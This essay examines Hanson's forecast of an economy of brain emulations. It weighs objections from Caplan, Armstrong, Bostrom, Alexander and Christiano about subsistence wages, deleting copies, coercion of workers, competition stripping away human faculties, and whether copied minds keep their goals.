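Poverty would be different for software. An emulation doesn't need food and would feel hunger only if its software produced the sensation. *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Caplan quotes, adds that poor emulations need not suffer exhaustion, sickness, grime or sudden death. Most jobs would be at least modestly challenging, entertainment would be excellent, and poverty would carry less shame than it does today because nearly everyone would be poor. But poor emulations would lack time, because an hour of rest uses as much hardware as an hour of work at the same speed, and they have to pay for both out of their wages.

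Some arrangements would stretch that time. The blogger Scott Alexander explains several in *Book Review*, with examples of his own. Each morning an employer could make a thousand copies of one original, work them for twenty-four hours and delete them, while the original spent every day on holiday. Every worker would then remember a life of almost constant holiday, although about 99.9 per cent of the minds running at any moment would be at work. Retirement could also be cheap. If a year at normal speed costs $100, an emulation with $10 in savings could run at a thousandth of that speed for 10 cents a year, which a bond paying 1 per cent would cover indefinitely. The emulation would experience about a week every twenty years, and Alexander suspects that a war would destroy its data centre within what felt to it like a few minutes.

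These examples support the claim that life at subsistence could be pleasant, but they also show that the life a copy remembers could differ from the one it lives. A copy that remembers a thousand holidays may start the day in excellent spirits, which is a real benefit to it. But only the original took those holidays, and the thousand copies spend every hour working. Whether the arrangement is good therefore depends mainly on what the working day feels like.

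### Armstrong's objection and Hanson's reply

The mathematician Stuart Armstrong raised the possibility, in an online post about Hanson's scenario, that emulations who love life and accept low pay would multiply and then die in huge numbers against their wishes. Hanson's 1994 article already describes how this could happen. A copy made for a risky venture might run out of money, and its creditors would then have it "evicted" from its hardware. A subsistence wage leaves nothing to spare, so in the worked example, if monthly pay varied evenly around 0.05, about half of the workers would fall short in any given month. Those without savings, insurance or a generous family of copies would face deletion. A family could pool its income to carry members through a bad month, but a fall in demand for the family's one trade would hit every member at once.

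Hanson replied that Armstrong seemed to regard the lives of typical animals and typical humans in history, almost all of whom were also poor, as not worth living. If Armstrong thought his own life worthwhile, Hanson argued, he must see people like himself as a rare exception, and might wonder whether his existence justified what his ancestors had suffered. Hanson added that any competitive world contains a great deal of death, broadly defined, but that this need not cause much terror, since fear depends on how people think about their own end.

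Armstrong answered that he would rather his ancestors had had better lives than been more numerous. He was not trying to preserve people like himself, and would accept a future without mathematicians, or without any copy of him, if that avoided a world full of poverty and death.

Hanson is right that low income does not by itself make a life bad, but his comparison with the past gives only limited support to the claim that poor emulations would live well. Most past people were poor, but they also had children. Hanson expects emulations to have very few, because raising a child is a poor investment when one can copy a trained adult. He calls the desire for children perhaps the hardest human value to change. Someone who wants a family but cannot have one in such an economy has lost something that medieval peasants often had. Even if most past lives were worth living, we can infer little about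 emulations from that, because both their minds and their conditions would be different.

### Whether ending a copy is a death

Employers would deliberately delete many emulations. Alexander imagines a surgeon who sleeps well once. The hospital saves the rested mind, runs a copy until it tires, then deletes that copy and loads a fresh one for the next operation. If all 10,000 workers in the example ran this way around the clock, at human speed and in eight-hour shifts, there would be 30,000 deletions a day. If each deletion is the death of a person, this economy would kill about eleven million people a year.

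Hanson compares the end of an emulation's short-lived copy to a party that a guest was too drunk to remember. The guest has lost an evening rather than a life, and the emulation has likewise lost only what happened since the copying. Exolymph (2016), an online newsletter, calls this a fallacy because it treats a cloned consciousness as a continuous one. It quotes a commenter on a similar puzzle about a duplicate on Mars, who says that if the copying destroys the person on Earth, that person is gone, however similar the duplicate is.

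The drunk guest wakes up the next morning missing a memory, whereas the surgeon's copy never wakes up, and the mind that starts the next shift never experienced the last one. But almost everything that made the copy who it was continues elsewhere, including its character, its relationships and all but a few hours of its memories. Someone who thinks survival means that those things continue can reasonably regard deletion as a small loss, but someone who thinks it requires an unbroken stream of experience cannot.

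The length of a copy's life matters on the first view. Deleting a copy after eight hours destroys eight hours of unshared memory. A copy that has worked for thirty years has friends the original never met and opinions the original might not share, so deleting it is no longer like forgetting a party. An emulation could also agree in the morning that one of its copies should end at five o'clock, and the copy could change its mind before then.

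Whether deletion is a death or no worse than forgetting matters a great deal for the value of the future, though Alexander remarks that it hardly matters for the forecast, since selection favours emulations who don't mind deletion. If it is no worse than forgetting, the surgeon's arrangement looks quite good, since nearly every hour is lived by someone fresh and absorbed in skilled work. If it is a death, the arrangement is good only if a pleasant shift outweighs the loss of everything the copy might have gone on to do.

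### How owners would treat their workers

Caplan's harshest criticism of Hanson's book is that it overstates emulations' quality of life. He grants that software need not feel hunger or exhaustion, but asks why owners wouldn't threaten workers with them. Hanson argues that employers rarely use pain today, which suggests that it does not motivate people well in advanced jobs. Caplan replies that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. He points to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit, feared execution, and built the bomb quickly.

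In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that slaves in Stalinist Russia and Nazi Germany were not known for high productivity. He argued that threats seem to help only with routine physical labour, and that the best model for emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates with pain. In his reply at Econlib, Caplan said that the camps existed to crush enemies, not to maximise output, and that the research on motivating workers mostly covers people who can leave. He also argued that terror would work better on copies, because an owner who doesn't know what his slaves can do must set quotas blindly, and if he threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile, he has to kill nine-tenths of his workforce.

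Copying would remove that ignorance. Caplan (2016) suggests that an owner could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and then demand as much from all the others. This is the strongest part of his case, and Hanson had anticipated some of it. In a 1994 article, Hanson wrote that someone could use drugs or torture to reshape an emulation's values, restarting from the same saved mind after each attempt. He did not recommend this and thought ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary, but he expected that if it worked, someone would do it.

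Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, doubted that owners would know so much. Test results are useful only if the work stays much the same. A human who checked on fast emulations once a day would see each one only once every three or four years of its own life, and top managers would do millennia of work between visits. Owners could appoint emulations as overseers, but McCluskey expected emulated managers to sympathise with their staff for the same reasons human managers do.

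Caplan's own view of who would be copied also weakens the argument that owners would rule by terror. In his first review he asks why owners wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics content to serve without complaint. Such workers would need few threats. An owner who could choose from billions of people would probably find someone who loved the job, which would be cheaper than frightening someone who hated it. The resulting workforce might also be reasonably happy, though servile.

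Hanson doubts that owners would want extreme docility. In *The Future of Slavery*, a review of research on slavery, he found no data on docile slaves, so he turned to personality research. Passivity correlates most strongly with neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, and neurotic people are less productive. This is weak evidence about emulations, because a correlation across the whole population leaves room for many docile people who are calm and brilliant, and employers need only a few. Hanson's historical evidence is firmer. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and they were still recognisably human, with quarrels and families.

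Caplan thinks emulations would probably be enslaved, and treated worse than animals, because most people would not see them as human. In Caplan (2016), he compares them to videogame characters and cites episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which sympathy vanishes once someone who looks human turns out to be a machine. He expects the law to reflect this lack of sympathy, and the first owners to choose docile minds and keep control. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson objects that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. Volunteers would therefore have a reason to demand promises of decent treatment, but that does not ensure that anyone would keep those promises to later copies.

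History does not settle this dispute. Hanson says in his review that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common. The economist Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, replied that some of the review's statements were wrong and others were open to challenge. In any case, no past slave owner could duplicate a worker or restart one from a copy saved the day before. Much also depends on which people are emulated, and according to Hanson, in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Caplan said that no standard academic theory predicts this.

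Caplan considers his scenario a "great outcome". He does not think emulations would be conscious, so in his view tormenting them would be no worse than shredding paper, while biological humans would be rich and safe. Most respondents in Caviola and Saad's survey thought emulations could be conscious. Someone who accepts Caplan's economics but believes emulations would be conscious would expect a world of slaves who feel their torment.

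### Wanting to live, working well and feeling well

The website for *The Age of Em* states that to most emulations, "it seems good to be an em". That is probably true, but it is weaker evidence that their lives are worth living than it appears. Suppose a thousand people consider letting lenders copy them at subsistence pay. If 990 refuse, and the ten who agree are copied until there are billions of them, almost every emulation will say that its life is worth having. This would happen even if the 990 had judged the life correctly, because they would have no copies among the emulations.

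People might accept hard lives for different reasons. Some have a cheerful temperament and would enjoy a life that most people could not bear. Others dread death, feel a duty to work or cannot imagine stopping, and would carry on however they felt. Drug addicts can crave something they no longer enjoy, and people might crave life in the same way. Lenders have no reason to distinguish between these workers as long as all of them repay. The difference may hardly matter if a life goes well when the person gets what he wants, but it could decide whether these lives are good or bad in total if a life's value depends on how it feels.

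Consent to copying is even weaker evidence, because the person who consents only imagines the life that the copy will have to live. An egoist who didn't care about his copies could agree to almost any terms, and each copy would wake up bound by them, perhaps in debt for its own hardware. Someone can also want their own life to continue without judging it worth creating. A woman of sixty may be glad to carry on because of her husband, her cat and a holiday in June, and still see no reason to create a second woman to live through the same sixty years.

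Productivity and happiness can also diverge. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group summary of a chapter from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists some reasons to expect happy emulations: selection would probably favour people who like work, and emulations would escape injury and some other present sources of misery. But it also lists reasons for doubt, since it isn't obvious that happiness makes people work harder, or that an emotion which helped our ancestors would still be useful. The link with neuroticism is some evidence that miserable people are worse workers in most jobs today, but it mainly suggests that severe distress is costly to employers. A mildly anxious proofreader may catch more errors than a contented one, and an employer who can compare thousands of altered copies could find out how much anxiety is best for output.

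Hanson expects successful families to keep leisure that earns back its cost and drop the rest. The same pressure would favor whichever feeling made minds more productive, even if that feeling were dread and its advantage over joy were slight. The economic argument works only if productive minds are mostly happy, but the market rewards them only for being productive. Hanson does not claim to have proved that the result would be good. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he says that if people study the details and still want to disown such descendants, he "cannot confidently say" they are wrong.

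### When large numbers make things worse

Large numbers strengthen the case for a floor only if the average life is good. If each of the 10,000 workers in the example has a life worth 0.1, the total is 1,000. If each life is instead slightly bad, at −0.1, the total is −1,000, and 500 capital owners with lives worth 1 apiece would offset only half of that. Economic progress would then do harm, because halving the cost of running a copy would quadruple the population to 40,000 and lower the workers' total to −4,000, even though output would double.

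It is also not enough for most lives to be good. If 99 per cent of emulations have lives worth 1 and the other 1 per cent have lives worth −100, the total is slightly negative. Hanson warned in a 1994 article that thieves who stole one copy of an emulation could turn it into millions of tortured slaves. A defender of the floor therefore has to rule out a small but very miserable minority as well as a miserable majority.

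Large numbers of copies might also count for less than they seem to. Hanson thinks copies would diverge quickly enough that they should mostly count separately. Hughes suggested that tightly linked copies might never become separate selves, so a family of them could be either one very rich individual or "a bazillion very poor" ones. If a thousand nearly identical working days are not worth a thousand times as much as one, a vast workforce of copies adds less good, and perhaps less bad, than the same number of distinct workers would.

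Another objection accepts that poor lives can be good but denies that a future should be judged by adding up their value. The essay *For The People Who Are Still Alive* imagines a universe with 999 babies born in happy regions for every one born in an unhappy region. If the happy regions had ten times as many babies, each with a tenth of the quality of life, the proportion born there would rise to 9,990 out of 9,991, but everyone there would be much worse off. The essay favours having the largest possible proportion of one's future selves lead happy lives over having more selves. Philosophers use the name "repugnant conclusion" for the opposite view, that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Hanson told Hughes that it had never seemed repugnant to him.

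Hughes and Hanson's disagreement over wages depends on whether lives at subsistence wages would be worth living. Hughes wanted laws that would cap the working week at 50 hours and reserve at least 30 per cent of an emulation's processing for its own enrichment. Hanson answered that the only way to raise wages a lot was to prevent most emulations from existing. The worked example supports him, since a legal wage of 0.10 instead of 0.05 cuts the workforce from 10,000 to 2,500. Someone who adds up welfare should support that law only if it makes each remaining life more than four times as good. Hughes rejected that way of counting because he thought that only existing people have rights and that nobody wrongs an emulation by never creating it.

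Hanson also doubted that any government could raise emulations' wages much above ten times their market level. He imagined an employer named John Smith, who needs 10,000 workers in a world where hardware costs $1 a year and the legal minimum wage is $100. Smith could pay a million dollars, or he could secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and his copies would be unlikely to report him. His crime would add thousands of lives to the world, which would be good or bad depending on what life is like at the market wage. Even if those lives were bad, Smith would have consented to them, and his copies would quite possibly insist that they were glad to be there.

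## Whether competition would take the human mind apart

Poor emulations can have good working lives only while employers hire minds with all their faculties. The owner of a mind in software could remove a faculty that a job does not use, or swap it for a better one. If the altered mind earned more, it could pay for more copies of itself. Such competition could produce either of the rivals that Bostrom fears, the unconscious outsourcers or the joyless drudges. He does not predict either and claims only that we should not be confident of a good outcome by default, so his argument depends on how plausible each step towards them is.

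### The mindless outsourcers

In the outsourcing scenario, some people first become emulations and make many copies of themselves, while neuroscience and artificial intelligence gradually improve. Eventually engineers can isolate single faculties, such as arithmetic or language, and connect them to faculties from other minds. These modules may need training before they can communicate. Modules that follow a common standard cooperate more easily and so earn more, which draws others to the standard. If several standards survive, some modules may specialise in translating between them.

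An emulation in this economy rents time on an arithmetic service instead of doing its own sums. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module that reads its goals and makes its personal decisions. Some emulations would rather do these things themselves. Bostrom compares them to people who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans, and expects them to lose out to more efficient rivals.

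The scenario depends on four premises:

1. Engineers can separate human faculties and recombine them across minds.
2. For most work, rented specialist faculties are cheaper or better than the ones a person already has.
3. Emulations that rent more of their faculties therefore gain resources and multiply faster.
4. Systems assembled in this way eventually contain nobody who has experiences.

Renting also has costs. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase explained that companies do some work themselves because finding a supplier, agreeing terms and checking the result can cost more than the supplier saves. An emulation that rented its judgment would similarly have to explain its situation to the service every time. Bostrom points to the economic literature on this question but does not review it, so his paper leaves open how far outsourcing would be worthwhile.

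The economics also does not imply that nobody would be left, and Bostrom says the answer may depend on what the new systems are like. Most people assume that a corporation has no consciousness beyond that of its staff, and that a neurosurgeon harms nobody by removing a piece of brain if the rest works better without it. If a colony of modules is like a corporation, and each module is like the removed tissue, a society made of them contains nobody. But a functionalist could reply that a large colony might have the organisation that consciousness requires, wherever its parts came from. That would depend on how the modules exchanged information, and their owners would choose the arrangement that earned most. A milder loss is that minds that outsource much of their thinking become less distinct as individuals, according to *Superintelligence 18*'s summary of Bostrom's later book.

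### All work and no fun

Bostrom's other scenario does not depend on modules. People enjoy love, play and friendship for their own sake because enjoying them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In a future economy, the most successful workers might do nothing but intense, repetitive labour to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Competition could eliminate leisure among emulations if leisure takes more hardware time than it earns back and some emulations are willing to do without it. Nobody would have to engineer the first such workers. Bostrom thinks it safe to assume that at least some people alive today would upload, copy themselves many times and happily give up leisure if that helped them multiply.

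Bostrom argues that selection has not yet adapted human desires to present conditions, so the survival of dancing and joking through every economic change so far offers little reassurance. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but hardly anyone does, because few people strongly desire reproduction for its own sake. Groups already differ in how fast they grow. According to figures Bostrom cites, Hutterite women, whose religious community opposes birth control, have nine children on average, while university-educated women have 35 per cent lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. Such differences change a human population slowly because generations are long. Emulations could copy themselves almost instantly, so any mismatch between their tastes and their economy would disappear much sooner.

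The argument shows that the survival of play until now is weak evidence that play helps minds compete, but it gives no reason to think that drudgery would help them more. Repetitive work is also the easiest to hand over to simple programs, so the jobs left for conscious workers might be varied, and an economy could eliminate leisure without making work dull.

### Play as advertising

Bostrom acknowledges that a mismatch with modern conditions cannot fully explain play, because people already did apparently useless things in the Pleistocene, and other animals do them too. Biologists explain many such displays as signals that are hard to fake. Only a fit peacock can sustain an extravagant tail, so peahens that prefer such tails get fitter mates. Human wit and music may advertise a good mind in the same way. If so, emulations might keep playing because play would win them allies or customers,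 and consciousness might survive as a sign of other useful qualities.

Bostrom finds this hard to rule out but gives three objections. One is that many displays in nature serve to attract mates, whereas emulations reproduce by copying. Copying removes only part of the motive for display, since an emulation would still have to impress employers, lenders and friends.

His objection about auditing is more damaging. Professional lenders already rely more on bank statements and certificates of ownership than on designer suits and Rolex watches. Future auditors might inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities. A false certificate would still be hard to obtain, but for an honest emulation, getting a true certificate would take far less effort than a lifetime of brilliant conversation. Copying would make such checks even easier, because an employer could run a copy for a day and look at its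 work.

An inefficient signal can still last a long time. One participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion gives the example of education, which on Caplan's account largely serves to show that graduates conform. People who want to look conventional cannot easily switch to a more efficient signal, because switching is unconventional. The same problem might delay the change to auditing, but a clan of copies that all trusted one auditor could make the change together.

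Bostrom also points out that extravagant display need not be worth having. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, competing chiefs publicly destroyed great wealth. Gang violence can also be a form of display. He says future signals might resemble a nightingale's song or a toad's croak, and selection would favour whichever was more convincing for the resources it used. Display could therefore preserve something that looks like play but lacks what makes play good.

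### Whether the mind comes as a package

A better defence of human minds is that their parts work well only together. Bostrom raises this possibility himself. An arithmetic module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit the same executive module. Standard parts would then be almost useless, and the most efficient unit might be a bundle of faculties about as large as a human mind.

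Hanson develops the idea in *A Tangled Task Future*. He calls a task tangled when it belongs to a dense network of tasks that people must coordinate in detail. He thinks automation starts with the least tangled tasks, just as someone sorting out a pile of knotted cables starts with the loosest one. Operating a machine is a fairly loose task. Managing people, resolving conflicts and judging quality are more tangled, and more tangled work tends to pay better.

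According to Hanson, the brain contains a wide range of mental tools. The size of the skull limited how many tools evolution could add, but evolution had a very long time to find good ways of connecting them. Two networks are especially tangled, one for attention, working memory and decisions, and the other for mind-wandering, long-term memory and self-reflection. By contrast, programmers often have to throw away a large system because adapting it has made it too fragile. Hanson also observes that software written by an organisation is less well integrated than software written by one person, and he suspects that software written by other software would be even less integrated.

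Human minds also have an advantage because languages, contract law, firms and tools all developed to suit human brains. Hanson therefore suggests that human minds could become legacy systems, like an old program that a bank keeps adapting because so much else depends on it. He thinks this could happen even in a competitive world with no central power to protect them. Hanson (2016) adds in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* that developers would mostly look for small changes that made emulations more productive in existing jobs, so minds and jobs would gradually change together.

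In reply to the package argument, Bostrom suggests that human minds may be the best design only under the constraints of biology. Nobody can copy a single faculty from a living brain or link two brains with a high-bandwidth connection, and nerve tissue cannot support every possible design. Emulation would remove all of these limits. Parts that work superbly together under them might then be a poor choice, and there might be no niche left for human-like minds.

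In *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), Kaj Sotala fears that minds freed from human limits would lose their humanity. He compares them to viral RNA in a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. Spiegelman put a strand of the RNA in a dish with the raw materials for copying itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat or do anything except reproduce, and after 74 generations it had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220. The experiment shows how quickly selection can remove parts that have no use. But Spiegelman supplied everything the RNA needed, whereas emulations would have to earn their hardware in a complicated economy, where many human faculties might still be useful.

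Present technology offers a little evidence on how separable those faculties are. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list exchange, one participant argues that engineers have had only limited success in rejuvenating old software by reorganising it. The other points to brain-machine interfaces, which use a few hundred electrodes and some signal processing to move a limb while bypassing the cerebellum and the spinal cord. These interfaces are impressive, but commands to a limb are among the easier things to extract from a brain. Replacing someone's memory while leaving their judgment intact would be much stronger evidence that the faculties are separable, and Hanson's account predicts that it would be much harder.

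Employers might not need to recombine minds if they could just remove parts of them. A reader of Hanson's post *Can Human-Like Software Win?* argues that most jobs use only part of a person. A helpline worker could understand that a caller was angry without being able to take offence, and a programmer could do without sexual desire or a wish for glory. Another reader replies that cells kept most of their machinery when they joined into larger organisms. But human red blood cells lose their nuclei as they mature, which helps them carry oxygen, and even cells that keep all their machinery function as parts of the organism rather than living independently.

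Hanson wrote that post after asking his Twitter followers about the issue in August 2017. Only a quarter expected human-like software to lose badly to the kinds of software people write today. Most of those who expected it to lose thought that entirely new kinds would beat both. Hanson concludes that people have no specific reason to expect human-like minds to lose and are expressing a general belief that competition brings change. He may be right about his followers, but if an unfamiliar kind of software displaced everything that can enjoy its life, the value would be lost even if today's software were displaced too.

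The package argument also offers less protection than it first appears to. Hanson expects descendants of human minds to keep the two central networks and attach new modules to them, which is already partial outsourcing. If those networks are what make a person conscious, the descendants might still have experiences but might not have a sense of humour. Hanson concedes in *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy* that emulations would look for ways to take emulations apart, and would succeed more often than biological humans could. He argues that human designs would still last through more doublings of the economy than if ordinary software replaced people directly. At one doubling a month, fifty extra doublings would take about four years.

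### Drugged workers in an economy for nobody

Alexander extends Bostrom's worry by imagining a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a design algorithm and its chief executive with a business program. Later its only shareholders are automated banks, and its batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated firms. Each change raises profits. By the end, the economy can open mines, build factories and perhaps conquer other planets, but it benefits no one. Alexander calls this the Ascended Economy and credits the idea to the writer Nick Land, though he warns that he may be misreading Land.

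He places emulations on a spectrum between today's economy and that one. Emulations with leisure come fairly early on it, followed by emulations without leisure, and then by emulations whose minds their owners have adjusted. Hanson suggests in his book that emulations may suppress their sexuality, since sex takes time and they do not need it to reproduce. Alexander expects this to happen almost at once, because a high dose of an existing antidepressant can already suppress sexuality.

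Stronger adjustments would build on drugs and surgery that doctors already understand. Stimulants help people concentrate but can harm the body and cause addiction. An emulation has no body to harm, and its owner could apply the effect to a single brain region and reload a backup if something went wrong. Owners could also test adjustments on thousands of copies. Alexander worries most about control of the brain's reward centres. An employer who could switch a worker's pleasure on and off would have more power than any slave owner, and the worker might never want to think about anything except the task. The workers would at least enjoy themselves if employers used this power generously, but Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between such a world and one with no people, and isn't sure what it would mean to call the workers conscious.

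The package argument has less force here than against Bostrom's outsourcers, because nobody has to extract a module or connect it to a stranger's mind. Stimulants work on brains even though brains are as tangled as Hanson says.

Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander underrates how useful human behaviour is. Breaks make even well-motivated people more productive, and a wandering mind may notice a problem that a focused one would miss. Workers who attend only to their tasks often lose out to those who build ties with colleagues, and love and sex help people form and keep relationships. Hanson thinks it would make more sense to repair and adapt these traits than to discard them. He adds that Alexander, who writes long, careful essays while holding a demanding job as a psychiatrist, would probably not produce much more if drugs made him forget sex and concentrate harder.

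These are good reasons to doubt that the first emulations would be mindless drones, and Hanson claims little more, offering no "long term assurances". But some of the traits he defends are useful only because humans cannot copy themselves. *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Alexander quotes, estimates that mental fatigue lowers performance by 0.1 per cent a minute and that rest restores 1 per cent a minute, so workers need about a tenth of the day for breaks. An employer who can load a freshly rested copy every hour needs no breaks. Mind-wandering is harder to replace, because nobody knows in advance what it will produce. Even so, a firm might let one copy in ten daydream and keep the other nine working.

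Hanson also objects that Alexander seems to see value only in leisure, although the people most of us admire tend to be workaholics. That is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks hard work makes a life worthless. But an admired workaholic usually chose the work and can think about other things, unlike Alexander's drugged worker.

### Losing value in one step or in a million

One reply to these fears distinguishes between losing what matters in a single visible step and losing it in millions of small ones. Suppose that only one feature matters, everyone agrees what it is, anyone can check whether an emulation has it, and emulations without it are cheaper to copy. People who value the feature then have a reason not to fill the world with copies that lack it. Those who make such copies anyway may never have cared much about the feature, and the copies may do little harm if their owners keep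 firm control of them.

This reassurance depends on people being able to notice the loss. If the feature is consciousness, they might never know it was gone. Happiness is an intermediate case because it is real but hard to measure. Farming or industry may have lowered human happiness more or less permanently, and preventing either would have taken unusual worldwide coordination. Even if most people care about the feature, that doesn't help much if a few who don't care can outbreed them.

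Gradual loss is harder to resist. Someone offered twice as much of everything else in return for a millionth of the features she values would be foolish to refuse, and equally foolish to refuse the next such offer. She might let a satellite system do her navigating, then software do her writing, until it is hard to say how much of her remains. The last step may be as easy to see as any single loss, but by then she has little left to protect.

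The example assumes that value is spread evenly among a million features, but some may matter far more than others. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's model, value is a product of separate factors, so losing one factor entirely would reduce the total to zero. Someone who knew which features were essential could keep them and trade the rest, but a person making her four-hundred-thousandth small trade might not notice that she was giving up an essential one.

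### How quickly a small disadvantage would matter

A participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion describes how a slight difference in reproduction could decide the outcome. If 99 per cent of emulations make one copy a year, and the other 1 per cent make an extra copy every ten years, the faster copiers eventually vastly outnumber the rest. None of these writers calculates how long this would take. By this report's own arithmetic, if every copy goes on to make copies, the two groups multiply by 2 and 2.1 each year, and the minority catches up after about 94 years. By then the majority has grown more than 10²⁸ times over, so the room for growth might run out first.

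Physical limits therefore restrict how far a faster-growing type can outgrow a slower one. Suppose a type of emulation that keeps some valued trait doubles 0.99 times for each time its rival doubles. Its size relative to the rival then halves every 100 rival doublings. Growing from a single atom to the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe would take the rival about 266 doublings, which would cut the slower type's relative size only about sixfold.

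If the rival grows by a factor *G*, a handicap of *h* divides the slower type's relative size by *Gʰ*. The table applies this to growth from one atom to 10⁸⁰ atoms, with both types starting at equal size.

| Handicap in growth | Relative size falls by a factor of | Final share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 1.2 | 45 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 6.3 | 14 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 10,000 | 0.01 per cent |
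| 10 per cent | 100 million | 0.000001 per cent |

No real economy would start from one atom. An emulation economy that began with 10³⁰ atoms, or about 47 tonnes of silicon, would have room for only 166 doublings. A 1 per cent handicap would then reduce relative size to about a third, and a 10 per cent handicap would reduce it to about one hundred-thousandth.

The same limit applies to the woman who trades away her features. If each trade doubled what remained, she could make at most 266 of them before the universe was full, and she would still have 99.97 per cent of her features. If she made a million trades, the average gain from each would have to be below 0.02 per cent. She might well decline to trade for so little gain, unless rivals who accepted such trades could take her place.

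The calculation also suggests that even a tiny share of the available matter could support a great deal of value. With a 10 per cent handicap over the full 266 doublings, the slower type would end up with only a hundred-millionth as many atoms as its rival, but it would still have about 10⁷², thousands of times as many as the Milky Way contains. If its members lived well, their lives would have enormous value in total, though almost all the value that could have been achieved would be lost. This assumes that each type keeps whatever it acquires and that the rival does not claim the remaining matter first.

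A small hardware cost can also become a large handicap in growth. Suppose an emulation costs 1.00 to run, earns 1.05 and spends the surplus on making copies. If it spends an extra 0.01 on music, its surplus falls from 0.05 to 0.04, so it grows about a fifth more slowly. Over 266 doublings, a 20 per cent handicap would divide its relative size by 10¹⁶. Near subsistence, even an inexpensive pleasure could therefore drastically shrink an emulation's relative size, unless the pleasure raised its output.

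Competition for the same jobs could act faster than any difference in growth. A reader of *Alexander on Age of Em* argues that companies would have no reason to refuse an emulation that did the same work with 10 per cent less processing power. If its developers charged 5 per cent of its wages as a licence fee, they could collect that share of a whole industry's wages until someone produced a better one, so many people would look for such savings. In the earlier example of 10,000 workers, pay of 0.05 just covered each one's running cost. If a trimmed emulation cost 0.045 to run, owners would add copies until there were about 12,300 workers and pay had fallen to 0.045. Every untrimmed worker would then earn a tenth less than it cost to run. Without savings or other income, it could not keep running for more than a few pay periods.

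Competition could continue after growth ended. Once every reachable atom was in use, extra work would bring no further expansion and whoever held the atoms could spend them on enjoyment, but one type could still displace another. Suppose that hardware leases come up for renewal each year and that the slower type's holdings shrink by 1 per cent relative to its rival's at every renewal. After a thousand years its relative size would have fallen about 23,000-fold, and since the total was fixed, nearly all of its members would be gone. The limit of 266 does not apply to renewals. Bostrom's solution is for a single worldwide authority to tax the rival and subsidise the eudaemonic type. Without such an authority, an emulation that owned its hardware outright could stay out of the bidding for as long as nobody took the hardware away.

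## Whether copied minds could keep their goals

An emulation that spends part of its small surplus on music multiplies more slowly than one that spends everything on making copies. But a patient emulation that loves music could copy itself as fast as its rivals while there were still resources to compete for, and spend what it had gained on music afterwards. If its copies still loved music by then, competition would have delayed what it cared about without destroying it.

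Bostrom fears that competition will change what minds are like and what they want. One reply is that minds could keep their goals, because selection acts on behaviour, and minds with very different goals have reason to behave alike while they compete.

### Why selection might favour patience

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano says he often hears people describe the future as a slide into cut-throat competition and vanishing empathy, and he thinks they are mostly wrong. Suppose one woman wants to fill the universe with happy people, and one man wants to fill it with copies of himself. She would be foolish to spend all her resources on making people happy while he expanded unchecked. Instead, she would gather and defend resources as he does, or join others to stop him, so that she still had a good share to use later.

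Christiano gives two reasons why evolution has not worked like this so far. First, animals, including humans, rarely plan far ahead, so natural selection gave them short-sighted drives that happen to lead to survival and offspring. Second, parents cannot reliably pass on their values. Each generation forms new ones, much as a charitable foundation that keeps hiring slowly takes on the values of the people available for hire. A mind that reasoned well about the distant future and could choose its successors' goals would avoid both problems. Christiano was writing about machine intelligence in general, but emulations are well suited to passing on goals because a copy starts with exactly the same goals as its original.

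He argues that selection among such minds would favour patience. Two emulations might start with equal fortunes that earn 5 per cent a year, with one spending four-fifths of its income and the other one-fifth. After 200 years the first would be about seven times as rich as at the start and the second about 2,550 times, so the patient one would hold more than 99 per cent of their combined wealth, whatever it planned to do with the money.

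As a protection for value, the argument needs four premises:

1. Digital minds can pass on their goals without error.
2. Those who care most about the distant future will save, copy and defend themselves as hard as any rival, whatever they ultimately want.
3. Patient minds will therefore come to control most resources, and selection will not discriminate between their goals.
4. The long-term goals that people start with are mostly good.

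Christiano bases the last premise on his own observations, mainly of academics and intellectuals, who he admits may be unrepresentative. In his experience, people thinking about the far future tend towards judgments that others would praise. They rarely want a significant fraction of civilisation's resources for themselves, and most would rather act on the views they would hold after reflection than fix today's views for ever. He expects a successful bargain between everybody's long-term interests to be perhaps ten times worse than his own ideal, and probably not a thousand times worse. A tenth of the best achievable value would be a low share, but an extraordinarily high minimum.

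### Exact copies do not stay exact

Software can compare a copied file with its original and repair any difference, so random copying errors need not alter an emulation's goals. But the copy begins to differ from the original once it starts running. Like the person it was copied from, it can learn, change its mind and be influenced by others, and it will face circumstances that person never met.

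Human values already change quickly without genetic change. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson says that people who reach old age find that their culture has changed "even apparently in its deepest values". If emulations ran a thousand times faster than humans, and their culture changed as much per subjective year as ours does, biological humans could see a lifetime's worth of change in the emulations' values every month.

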